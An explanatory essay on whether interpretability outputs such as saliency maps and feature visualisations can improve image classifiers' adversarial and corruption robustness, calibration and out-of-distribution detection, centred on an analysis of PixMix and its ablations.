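# Whether interpretability methods can improve neural network robustness and uncertainty estimation

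## What robustness, calibration and interpretability mean

Interpretability research tries to find out what a neural network has learned and which parts of an input drive its output. Robustness research measures how well a network keeps working when its inputs change, and research on uncertainty estimation measures how far a network's stated confidence can be trusted. Some researchers have tried to combine these subjects by feeding the output of an interpretability method, such as a map of influential pixels, back into training in the hope of making the network more reliable. Whether this works depends largely on what "reliable" means, because the word covers several properties and a network can gain one while losing another.

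### Logits, confidence and loss

Most of the experiments concern image classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$ and computes one score, or logit, for each of $K$ possible classes. (For a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers: 32 by 32 pixels in three colours.) The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that sum to one:

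$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the largest $p_i$, and that $p_i$ is its confidence. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the softmax gives about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the model predicts the first class with 84% confidence. Doubling all three logits leaves the prediction the same but raises the confidence to 98%. Confidence therefore depends partly on the scale of the logits, which matters for both attacks and calibration.

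Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 2.17 if the second is. A network that already classifies every training picture correctly can still lower this loss by becoming more confident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) offers this as an explanation of why large networks tend to be overconfident.

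### Four goals that come apart

| Goal | What happens to the input | What a good model does | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | An attacker changes it slightly, within a fixed limit | Still predicts the right class | Robust accuracy under a named attack |
| Corruption robustness | Noise, blur, weather or compression degrades it | Still predicts the right class | Average error over many corruptions |
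| Calibration | Nothing in particular | Gives a confidence that matches how often it is right | Calibration error |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection | It is unlike the training data, often from a new class | Gives it a score that sets it apart | AUROC |

A method can improve one of these properties while worsening another. In *PIXMIX*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) tested Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two pictures and their labels. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class image dataset, Mixup cut calibration error from 31.2% to 13.0%. But detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, with AUROC falling from 77.7% to 71.7%, and the model still failed on about 97% of pictures altered to fool it.

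### Attacks and how to measure resistance to them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an input that makes the model err. "Small" is commonly defined in two ways. The L-infinity limit caps the change to each input value at epsilon. The L2 limit caps the overall length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual limits are 8/255 (about 0.031) for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2.

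The two limits allow different attacks. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by 8/255 makes a change with an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. An attacker under the L2 limit can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the L-infinity limit. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, report that a CIFAR-10 model trained only against L2 attacks kept 60.8% accuracy under L2 attacks and only 19.6% under L-infinity attacks at these limits. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the norm, epsilon and attack are also given.

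The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. The attacker computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every input value, keeps only the sign of each derivative, and moves every value by epsilon in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

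Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The method is based on the idea that tiny changes to many inputs add up. If a score depends linearly on $n$ inputs through weights of average size $m$, the perturbation shifts that score by $\epsilon m n$, which is large when $n$ is in the thousands. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an epsilon of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which weakens the linear explanation.

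A single large step can overshoot or miss when the loss surface bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back inside the permitted region after every step. For the L-infinity limit, it clips each value to within epsilon of the original. Attackers usually start from a random point in the permitted region and may restart several times.

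Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned PGD into a defence. Their version of adversarial training aims at the weights that do best against the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each batch of pictures, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed pictures with their original labels. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8 (on the 0 to 255 scale), the resulting network scored 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. The same architecture reaches 95.2% on clean pictures after ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Networks trained on FGSM examples with the same limit showed no resistance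 to PGD.

The measured robustness of a single network fell by ten points when the attack improved. Accuracy under any given attack is only an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might succeed where this one failed. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found that standard PGD often overestimates robustness because of its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. The paper introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks to address this. Two are versions of PGD that shrink the step when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers and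 got a lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. AutoAttack has since become the usual test, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that by then gave AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences.

### Gradient masking

Many of those drops have a common cause, called gradient masking. FGSM and PGD need a gradient that points towards adversarial examples. A defence that spoils this gradient defeats both attacks, even if the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and some ran computations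 so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers built attacks that got around these obstacles, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was among the defences that did not rely on masking.

The scale of the logits can affect how many adversarial examples PGD finds. When a model's confidence is almost exactly 100%, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so close to zero that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided the logits of such a CIFAR-10 model by a constant. This didn't change any predictions or remove any adversarial examples, but PGD then found far more of them.

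Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that masking is likely: a one-step attack beats an iterated one, an attack without gradients beats one with them, or a larger epsilon does not raise the success rate. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list misses some cases and is not a conclusive test, so passing these checks proves less than researchers have often assumed. Masking is a direct concern for interpretability-based training because much of it works on the input gradient. For example, a penalty on large input gradients could flatten the loss close to each training image without removing the adversarial examples slightly further away.

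### Degraded inputs

Corruption robustness is a network's ability to handle inputs damaged in ways that no attacker chose. The standard benchmarks apply fifteen kinds of damage, such as fog, motion blur and compression, at five levels of severity each, and average the error. These tests don't search for the worst case, so gradient masking cannot inflate the score.

Researchers use the term "out-of-distribution" inconsistently. They distinguish covariate shift, in which familiar classes look different, from semantic shift, in which new classes appear. *COOkeD* (2025) treats inputs with only a covariate shift as familiar because the classifier should be able to label them. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count corrupted photographs among the inputs that a detector should flag. A detector should therefore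 accept a blurred photograph of a dog in the first benchmark but flag it in the second. Both aims are reasonable, but training a network to be insensitive to blur will presumably help with the first and may well hurt the second.

### Calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions it makes with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct. A model that makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration has to be measured over many predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong.

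Real confidences vary continuously, so the usual procedure sorts predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Suppose the same model makes another 300 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 195 right, which is 65%, a gap of 5 points. The ECE is then $\tfrac{100}{400}\times 20 + \tfrac{300}{400}\times 5 = 8.75$ points. Some researchers, including Hendrycks and colleagues, average the squared gaps and take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight and yields 10.9 points here.

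Binning can also hide errors. For example, a bin might hold 50 predictions at 82% confidence, all correct, and 50 at 98% confidence, 40 of them correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the measured gap is zero, although confidence differs from accuracy by 18 points in each group. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) describes this cancellation as a known weakness of binned scores. The measured gap also depends on whether the bins have equal widths or hold equal numbers of predictions. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) catalogues 82 calibration metrics, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

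Changing a network's calibration also takes little computation. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant, which the developer chooses on held-out data. This doesn't change which class the network predicts, and Guo and colleagues found that it often worked better than more complex corrections. Any interpretability-based method for improving calibration should therefore be judged against temperature scaling.

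### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An OOD detector gives each input a score and flags inputs whose scores fall on the wrong side of a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. If three familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three unfamiliar ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the familiar input scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 78%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

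A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors at the threshold used in practice. AUROC is therefore often reported with the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. One detector from Karmacharya and colleagues had an average AUROC of 92.4% but still accepted 26.4% of unfamiliar inputs at that threshold.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that calibration and out-of-distribution detection are different in kind, so a well-calibrated model's confidence may still be a poor detection score. Low confidence signals doubt about which known class to assign. An airplane may happen to share the features that separate cats from dogs, and a classifier for those two classes could then label it confidently. Using the network's internal activity instead of its confidence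 does not remove the problem. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured the distance between the dogs' internal features and those of the training pictures reached an AUROC of 53.7%, because the training task did not require features that distinguish dogs from cats.

### What interpretability methods produce

The input gradient is the derivative of the loss, or of one class's score, with respect to each input value. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass. If the score's derivative for a pixel is 2, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. This approximation holds only for very small changes to the image. FGSM and PGD use these same derivatives, which is one reason to suspect a link between interpretability and robustness.

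A saliency map displays the input gradient as an image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the absolute value of the gradient of a class score and kept the largest value across the three colours at each pixel, so bright spots mark the pixels whose change would move the score most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps change when a network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, stayed the same and resembled the output of a simple edge detector. The result depends somewhat on the task, since both methods pass the modified checks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), but a map can still look convincing while carrying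 little information about the model.

In feature visualisation, the researcher fixes the network's weights, starts from a blank or random image, and repeatedly changes the image by gradient ascent to raise the activity of a chosen neuron or channel, or a class score. Simonyan and colleagues maximised $S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2$, where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ for image $I$ and the second term penalises large pixel values. Without such restraints, the images from ordinary networks tend to look like meaningless patterns. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks give recognisable features even without these restraints. So robustness can improve interpretability, but it is harder to show that interpretability can improve robustness.

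A sparse autoencoder is a network trained on the internal activity of another network. Its encoder maps the activity at some layer to a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and its decoder is trained to reconstruct the original activity from that list. Karmacharya and colleagues used a version whose encoder keeps only the $k$ most active features and sets the rest to zero. The hope is that each feature then stands for a single concept. To name a feature, the researchers collected the 25 training images that activated it most and had a vision-language model describe what they share. The training objective does not guarantee that the images share anything that can be described.

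### Three routes into training

The output of an interpretability method can be used as training data. For example, PixMix, a method by Hendrycks and colleagues, blends feature visualisations into training photographs without changing the labels. Adversarial training also creates data from input gradients, but it uses the gradients only to raise the loss, and nobody needs to interpret them. It therefore serves as a baseline for the other methods.

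The trainer can also use the product in a penalty, or regulariser, by minimising $L + \lambda R$, where $R$ measures something unwanted about the model's explanations and $\lambda$ sets its weight. $R$ may be the size of the input gradient or, as in the work of Ganz and colleagues, the mismatch between the input gradient and a target gradient that looks meaningful to people. Because $R$ already contains a derivative, each training step must differentiate a derivative, which slows training.

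Finally, the trainer can use the product of an interpretability method to choose which internal features to change. For example, a sparse autoencoder might identify features that respond to image backgrounds, and the trainer can then suppress them or steer weight updates away from them.

All of this differs from inspecting a finished model. The detector of Karmacharya and colleagues uses features from a trained classifier without changing its weights or predictions. Inspection can show a user when to distrust a network, but it doesn't make the network more robust.

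### The replacement test

If a network trained in one of these ways does better than an ordinary one, the explanation may not be the reason. Feature visualisations add training images, and extra images often help. A gradient penalty constrains the network, and Guo and colleagues found that another constraint, weight decay (the standard penalty on large weights), kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. The most effective target gradients that Ganz and colleagues tried came from a diffusion model, a separately trained image generator, and the improvement may have come from what that model had learned.

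To separate these possibilities, researchers can replace the interpretability signal with an uninformative one and keep everything else the same, including the number of images, the strength of the penalty and the amount of computation. A gain can be attributed to the interpretability signal only if it shrinks after the replacement. Adebayo and colleagues applied the same logic to explanations when they randomised the network's weights.

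Goodfellow and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on adversarial training. Their MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on such examples. When they trained with random noise of the same maximum size, the error was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. The credit clearly goes to the direction of the gradient, and hardly any of it to the mere presence of altered pictures. (What the network had gained was resistance to FGSM, a weak attack, so the test settles where a gain came from and leaves open how much it is worth.)

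The choice of replacement matters because few signals are uninformative in every respect. Random noise lacks both visual structure and information about what neurons respond to, while a fractal lacks only the latter. If feature visualisations perform better than noise but no better than fractals, their advantage over noise comes from visual structure.

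## Training on pictures of what neurons respond to

PixMix is the main attempt to use feature visualisations as training data. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs blended with feature visualisations and fractals (patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales). The classifiers labelled corrupted images much more accurately and gave more reliable confidence estimates, but they remained easy to fool with adversarial attacks. Most of the improvement came from the blending procedure, and fractals alone accounted for much of the rest.

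The researchers chose feature visualisations for their complex structure, not for what they reveal about neurons. Random noise is hard to describe exactly but has no organisation, whereas fractals and feature visualisations contain contours, junctions and repeated shapes. The researchers hoped that exposure to such structure would make a network more reliable.

### How PixMix alters a photograph

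Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 14,230 fractals from curated collections on the art site DeviantArt and 4,700 feature visualisations from the online library OpenAI Microscope. The visualisations show what activates the early layers of several image classifiers. Early layers respond mostly to stripes, colours and textures, so the visualisations rarely resemble objects.

Suppose that a training photograph shows a bird. The computer alters it in four steps:

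1. It tosses a coin to decide whether to apply an ordinary alteration, such as a rotation. Here it rotates the bird.
2. It picks a number of mixing rounds between zero and four. Here it picks two.
3. In each round it picks a partner image, which is either a freshly altered copy of the original photograph or a picture from the collection, and combines the two by addition or multiplication. Here it adds a fractal in one round and multiplies by a striped feature visualisation in the next.
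4. It gives the result to the network with the original label, "bird", and the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

In simplified form, if a pixel has value $x$ in the current image and $m$ in the partner, the two ways of mixing are

$$x' = a x + b m \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = x^{a} m^{b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are random weights. With $x = 0.6$, $m = 0.3$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, addition gives 0.60 and multiplication gives 0.41. The weights don't have to sum to one, so a blend can be brighter or darker than both of its sources. The label stays the same because a fractal or a feature visualisation belongs to none of the classes.

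PixMix puts each training image through two mixing rounds on average. Each round has a 50% chance of using the picture collection, a quarter of which is feature visualisations. If the computer draws evenly from the collection, about 22% of training images contain a feature visualisation and about 39% contain no added picture. The main PixMix results therefore mostly reflect the effects of blending and fractals.

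### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). For ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained an already trained ResNet-50 for 90 more epochs. The baseline used only random cropping and flipping.

AugMix and Outlier Exposure, two of the other methods tested, are especially useful comparisons. AugMix blends several altered copies of the same photograph and adds no outside pictures. Outlier Exposure adds a second set of images that belong to none of the classes and trains the network to be uncertain about them.

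| Dataset | Training | Clean error | Corruption error | Calibration error | OOD AUROC | PGD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 4.4 | 26.4 | 22.7 | 91.9 | 91.3 |
| | AugMix | 4.3 | 12.4 | 9.4 | 89.2 | 86.8 |
| | Outlier Exposure | 4.6 | 25.1 | 13.0 | 98.4 | 92.9 |
| | PixMix | 4.2 | 9.5 | 3.7 | 97.0 | 82.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 21.3 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 77.7 | 96.8 |
| | AugMix | 20.6 | 35.4 | 18.8 | 84.9 | 95.6 |
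| | Outlier Exposure | 21.9 | 50.3 | 13.8 | 90.3 | 97.0 |
| | PixMix | 20.3 | 30.5 | 8.1 | 89.3 | 92.9 |
| ImageNet | Baseline | 23.9 | 78.2 | 12.0 | 79.7 | 100 |
| | AugMix | 22.8 | 71.0 | 9.2 | 84.2 | 100 |
| | PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 6.3 | 85.7 | 100 |

Lower is better in every column except AUROC. The calibration errors are root-mean-square values measured on corrupted pictures. The ImageNet corruption scores are relative to the errors of AlexNet, an older network, so they are not plain percentages and cannot be compared with the CIFAR scores.

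PixMix improved on the baseline in every measure where the baseline had room for improvement, and it did not lower clean accuracy. Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023) reproduced the improvement in corruption robustness in *IPMix*, where they retrained PixMix on four architectures with three random seeds each. The average corruption error fell from 50.0% to 30.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 25.8% to 9.1% on CIFAR-10, and repeated runs differed by only about 0.2 points.

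The accuracy gain probably explains part of the calibration gain, because an overconfident network becomes less overconfident when it classifies more corrupted pictures correctly, even if its confidence stays the same. But PixMix must have changed the confidences too, since on clean CIFAR-100 pictures accuracy rose by only one point while calibration error fell from 14.6% to 7.0%. Hendrycks and colleagues did not compare PixMix with temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of this improvement a developer could get by just rescaling the logits.

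The benefit also seems to be limited to changes in appearance. *OOD-CV-v2* (2023) tested PixMix, AugMix and training on stylised images, using a benchmark that varies one property of a scene at a time. These methods mainly helped with such changes, and slightly reduced performance on objects with unfamiliar shapes or poses. This is probably because blending changes a photograph's colours and textures but not the object's geometry. AugMix helped more than PixMix with classification and pose estimation.

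### Resistance to attack

PixMix does not make a network practically robust to adversarial perturbations. The evaluation used PGD with twenty steps and an L-infinity limit of 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit on CIFAR-10. Under this mild attack, PixMix raised accuracy from 3.2% to 7.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 8.7% to 17.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to zero for every method in the main comparison. The true robust accuracy on the CIFAR datasets may be even lower, because these figures come from PGD rather than the stronger AutoAttack.

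Adversarial training has almost the opposite effects. When Hendrycks and colleagues adversarially trained an ImageNet classifier with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, its corruption score worsened from 78.2 to 92.6 and its clean error rose from 23.9% to 45.5%. A developer who needs both corruption and adversarial robustness cannot assume that a method for one will also provide the other.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

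PixMix came close to Outlier Exposure at detecting unfamiliar inputs on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 89.3% against 90.3%. Outlier Exposure trains a network to give low-confidence predictions on strange images. The PixMix result is surprising because PixMix trains the network to confidently label a bird even when a fractal half hides it, which might be expected to make it too confident on unfamiliar inputs.

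However, the averages hide large differences between types of unfamiliar input. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested a network that classifies photographs of places, from a dataset called Places365, and listed the AUROC for each set of unfamiliar inputs:

| Unfamiliar input | Baseline | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Random black-or-white values | 47.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
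| Computer-generated blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Photographs of textures | 66.6 | 91.4 | 80.3 |
| House numbers | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | 63.0 | 86.5 | 71.5 |
| Other kinds of place | 61.5 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| **Average of all seven** | 64.2 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| **Average without the three synthetic sets** | 71.9 | 85.3 | 78.4 |

PixMix detected synthetic noise perfectly, which raised its average. Without the three synthetic sets, its advantage over the baseline shrinks from 23.4 points to 6.5, and it falls well behind Outlier Exposure. The CIFAR averages include the same three kinds of synthetic input, so they may be inflated too. A deployed classifier is more likely to receive photographs of unfamiliar objects than pure noise, and PixMix helps much less with those photographs.

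Independent tests of PixMix have had mixed results. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark of detection methods, PixMix had an AUROC of 93.1% for telling CIFAR-10 pictures from those of similar datasets, the best of any method compared. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended the tests to ImageNet, where the results were weaker. It divided unfamiliar images into a "near" group that is hard to detect and a "far" group that is easier, neither of which contains synthetic noise.

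When the detector used only the network's confidence, PixMix raised AUROC from 76.0% to 76.9% on the near group and from 85.2% to 85.6% on the far group. Zhang and colleagues ran each method only once on the full ImageNet, so differences this small may be noise. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, PixMix lowered AUROC on the near group from 83.3% to 82.2%.

A stronger detector called ASH removes much of the network's internal activity before computing its score. After PixMix training, its AUROC on the far group fell from 95.7% to 92.2%. After AugMix training, ASH improved on both groups, to 82.2% on the near group and 96.1% on the far group. AugMix uses no outside pictures, so this improvement requires neither fractals nor feature visualisations.

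Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the test in which corrupted and restyled photographs of known classes count as familiar. PixMix makes networks less sensitive to corruption, so it might help here, and with a confidence-based detector it did raise the near score slightly, from 60.8% to 62.5%. But with GradNorm, a detector that uses the size of a gradient, it lowered the far score from 83.5% to 70.0%.

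The weakness of Outlier Exposure is that it depends on the choice of outliers. It raised the near score on CIFAR-100 from 80.3% to 88.3%, but the training outliers resembled one of the test sets. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, it lowered the far score from 90.1% to 89.0%.

### What the added pictures contribute

Hendrycks and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with different pictures in the collection. They also ran it once without a collection, blending each photograph only with altered copies of itself.

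| What the trainer mixes in | Clean error | Corruption error | Calibration error | OOD AUROC | PGD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 21.3 | 50.0 | 31.2 | 77.7 | 96.8 |
| Altered copies only | 19.9 | 34.1 | 15.5 | 86.5 | 96.7 |
| 300,000 ordinary web images | 19.6 | 34.5 | 12.9 | 86.2 | 94.7 |
| Fractals | 20.3 | 32.3 | 8.7 | 88.9 | 95.5 |
| Feature visualisations | 21.5 | 30.3 | 9.9 | 88.1 | 91.5 |
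| Fractals and feature visualisations | 20.3 | 30.5 | 8.1 | 89.3 | 92.9 |

Blending with altered copies alone produced 82% of PixMix's improvement over ordinary training in corruption error, 68% in calibration and 76% in OOD detection. Hendrycks and colleagues describe removing the collection as severely harmful, which is fair compared with full PixMix, but most of the benefit over ordinary training remained on these three measures. Blending alone gave essentially no improvement in PGD error, so the added pictures account for PixMix's small gain there.

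Adding 300,000 ordinary web images did no better than adding none on corruption robustness or OOD detection, although it helped somewhat with calibration. The remaining gain therefore depends on something about how fractals and feature visualisations look, not just on having more pictures.

Comparing feature visualisations with fractals is the closest thing here to a test of whether the interpretability signal helps. Feature visualisations beat fractals by 2.0 points on corruption error and 4.0 points on PGD error, but did slightly worse on clean error, calibration and OOD detection. On ImageNet, visualisations from a single architecture gave a corruption score of 64.3, better than the 68.2 for fractals, with almost no difference in calibration or detection. Feature visualisations therefore seem to add some robustness beyond what fractals provide, at least to corruption.

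In the CIFAR-100 experiments in *MoireDB* (Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues, 2025), the average error was 3.0 points lower with feature visualisations than with fractals. Three of the fifteen types of corruption account for 78% of this advantage. Using feature visualisations instead of fractals reduced the error from 43.4% to 31.2% on Gaussian noise, from 36.7% to 28.6% on shot noise (the graininess of a photograph taken in poor light), and from 60.4% to 45.8% on glass blur. The difference was small on most of the other twelve.

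Matsuo and colleagues also replaced the collection with moiré images, which are interference patterns made by overlapping sets of concentric circles. A short formula generates these images, so they contain no information about any neural network. Using them gave a corruption error of 30.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 30.3% for feature visualisations. On CIFAR-10, the errors were 9.4% with moiré images and 9.5% with feature visualisations. This is strong evidence that the average gain in corruption robustness does not require pictures of what neurons respond to.

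Feature visualisations still gave lower error under Gaussian noise (31.2% versus 38.6%) and under PGD on CIFAR-10 (78.6% versus 84.2%). One guess is that early-layer visualisations contain a lot of fine texture, and learning to ignore it helps against noise and other small pixel changes.

A derivation by Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *S²-FracMix*, fits this guess. Suppose that the trainer adds a random pattern $\Delta$ to an image $x$, and that the patterns average to zero. For small patterns, the expected loss is approximately

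$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\Delta)\big] \approx L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H(x)\,\Sigma\big)$$

Here $H(x)$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and $\Sigma$ describes how the pattern's pixel values vary together. The second term is large when the loss curves sharply in directions where the patterns vary a lot. Training on the altered images therefore acts like a regulariser that flattens the loss in those directions.

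The derivation is about fractals, but its formula does not depend on where the patterns come from. Under this approximation, a feature visualisation can help only through its pixel statistics, so any other picture with the same statistics would help equally. The approximation is rough for PixMix because blending changes the images a lot and the added pictures do not average to zero.

The choice of pictures also matters less when the blending procedure is better, seemingly because a more varied procedure makes up for less useful pictures. IPMix, by Huang and colleagues, mixes patches as well as whole images and uses four mixing operations instead of two. Its corruption error on CIFAR-100 was 28.8% with PixMix's default collection, 28.6% with fractals alone, 28.4% with computer-generated contours, and 29.1% with "dead leaves", which are pictures of random overlapping shapes. In the original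 PixMix procedure, dead leaves were 5.7 points worse than the default collection.

### Whether knowledge leaks from another network

A feature visualisation depends on what a network has learned, so PixMix might pass knowledge from an old network to a new one, much as distillation does by training one network to imitate another. This is a particular concern on CIFAR. According to Matsuo and colleagues, the visualisations come from networks that mostly learned from ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs, while CIFAR-100 has only 50,000 for training.

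Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by using only visualisations from a ResNet with the same architecture and training data as the network they were training. The corruption score was 64.3, slightly better than the 65.8 for the full collection, and they concluded that distillation does not explain the results. The experiment rules out the idea that the gain depends on a larger or better-trained network, but a second network of the same kind could still provide a benefit. The experiment is also weak evidence about CIFAR, where the visualisations still bring in information from a much larger dataset.

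Another of their experiments is more informative about CIFAR because it removes both the second network and the outside data. Instead of using a fixed collection of feature visualisations, they computed them during training from the network being trained. The corruption error on CIFAR-100 was 31.4%, compared with 30.3% for the fixed visualisations and 34.1% for blending with altered copies only, so most of the extra corruption robustness remained. The PGD error was 90.6%, the lowest of any version. But OOD detection was hardly better than with altered copies only, at 86.7% against 86.5%, and calibration error rose to 12.7%.

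The results therefore suggest that outside knowledge is not needed for the gain in corruption robustness, but may contribute to calibration and OOD detection. The low PGD error could be because visualisations of the current network come from following its own gradients, which makes training on them a little like adversarial training. As in adversarial training, the trainer also has to keep computing new pictures, which Hendrycks and colleagues found much slower than using a fixed collection.

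A useful test, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not include, would be to train on visualisations of a network with random weights. These would come from the same optimisation procedure but contain nothing that a network had learned. If they worked as well as visualisations of a trained network, the learned features could not be responsible for the gain.

### Whether a visualisation has to explain its neuron

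Psychologists and machine learning researchers have found that people learn only a modest amount from feature visualisations. The visualisations would therefore be a poor basis for training if the method required them to describe neurons accurately.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine pictures that strongly activate one channel of a network and asked them which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing feature visualisations and 92% of the time after seeing ordinary photographs that activate the same channel. They also answered faster after seeing the photographs. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels that researchers had picked as especially easy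 to interpret gave only slightly better results.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports a harder test, in which people had to predict how a change to an image would affect a channel. They saw two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and chose the one that would activate the channel more strongly. A person who knows what the channel responds to should be able to tell which square hides it. People were right 67% of the time with feature visualisations and 60% with no reference pictures. Ordinary photographs were about as useful as the visualisations. The study therefore found no evidence that feature visualisation gives people a better causal understanding than ordinary photographs do, although supporters of the method claim that it isolates the cause of a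 neuron's response.

Both studies used a single network and one popular visualisation method, and newer methods may do better. *VITAL* (2025) reports that participants in a 58-person study described its pictures much more accurately than those from earlier methods.

PixMix could work just as well with visualisations that misrepresent their neurons, as long as they had similar shapes and textures. During training, the network gets no information about which neuron a picture came from, and the label describes only the original photograph.

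In experiments, people learned more about a neuron from ordinary photographs than from feature visualisations, but the photographs were less useful for blending into training images. This comparison is loose, because Hendrycks and colleagues used random photographs rather than ones that strongly activate particular neurons. A proper test would use several visualisation methods in the same training procedure and check whether the more informative ones make networks more robust.

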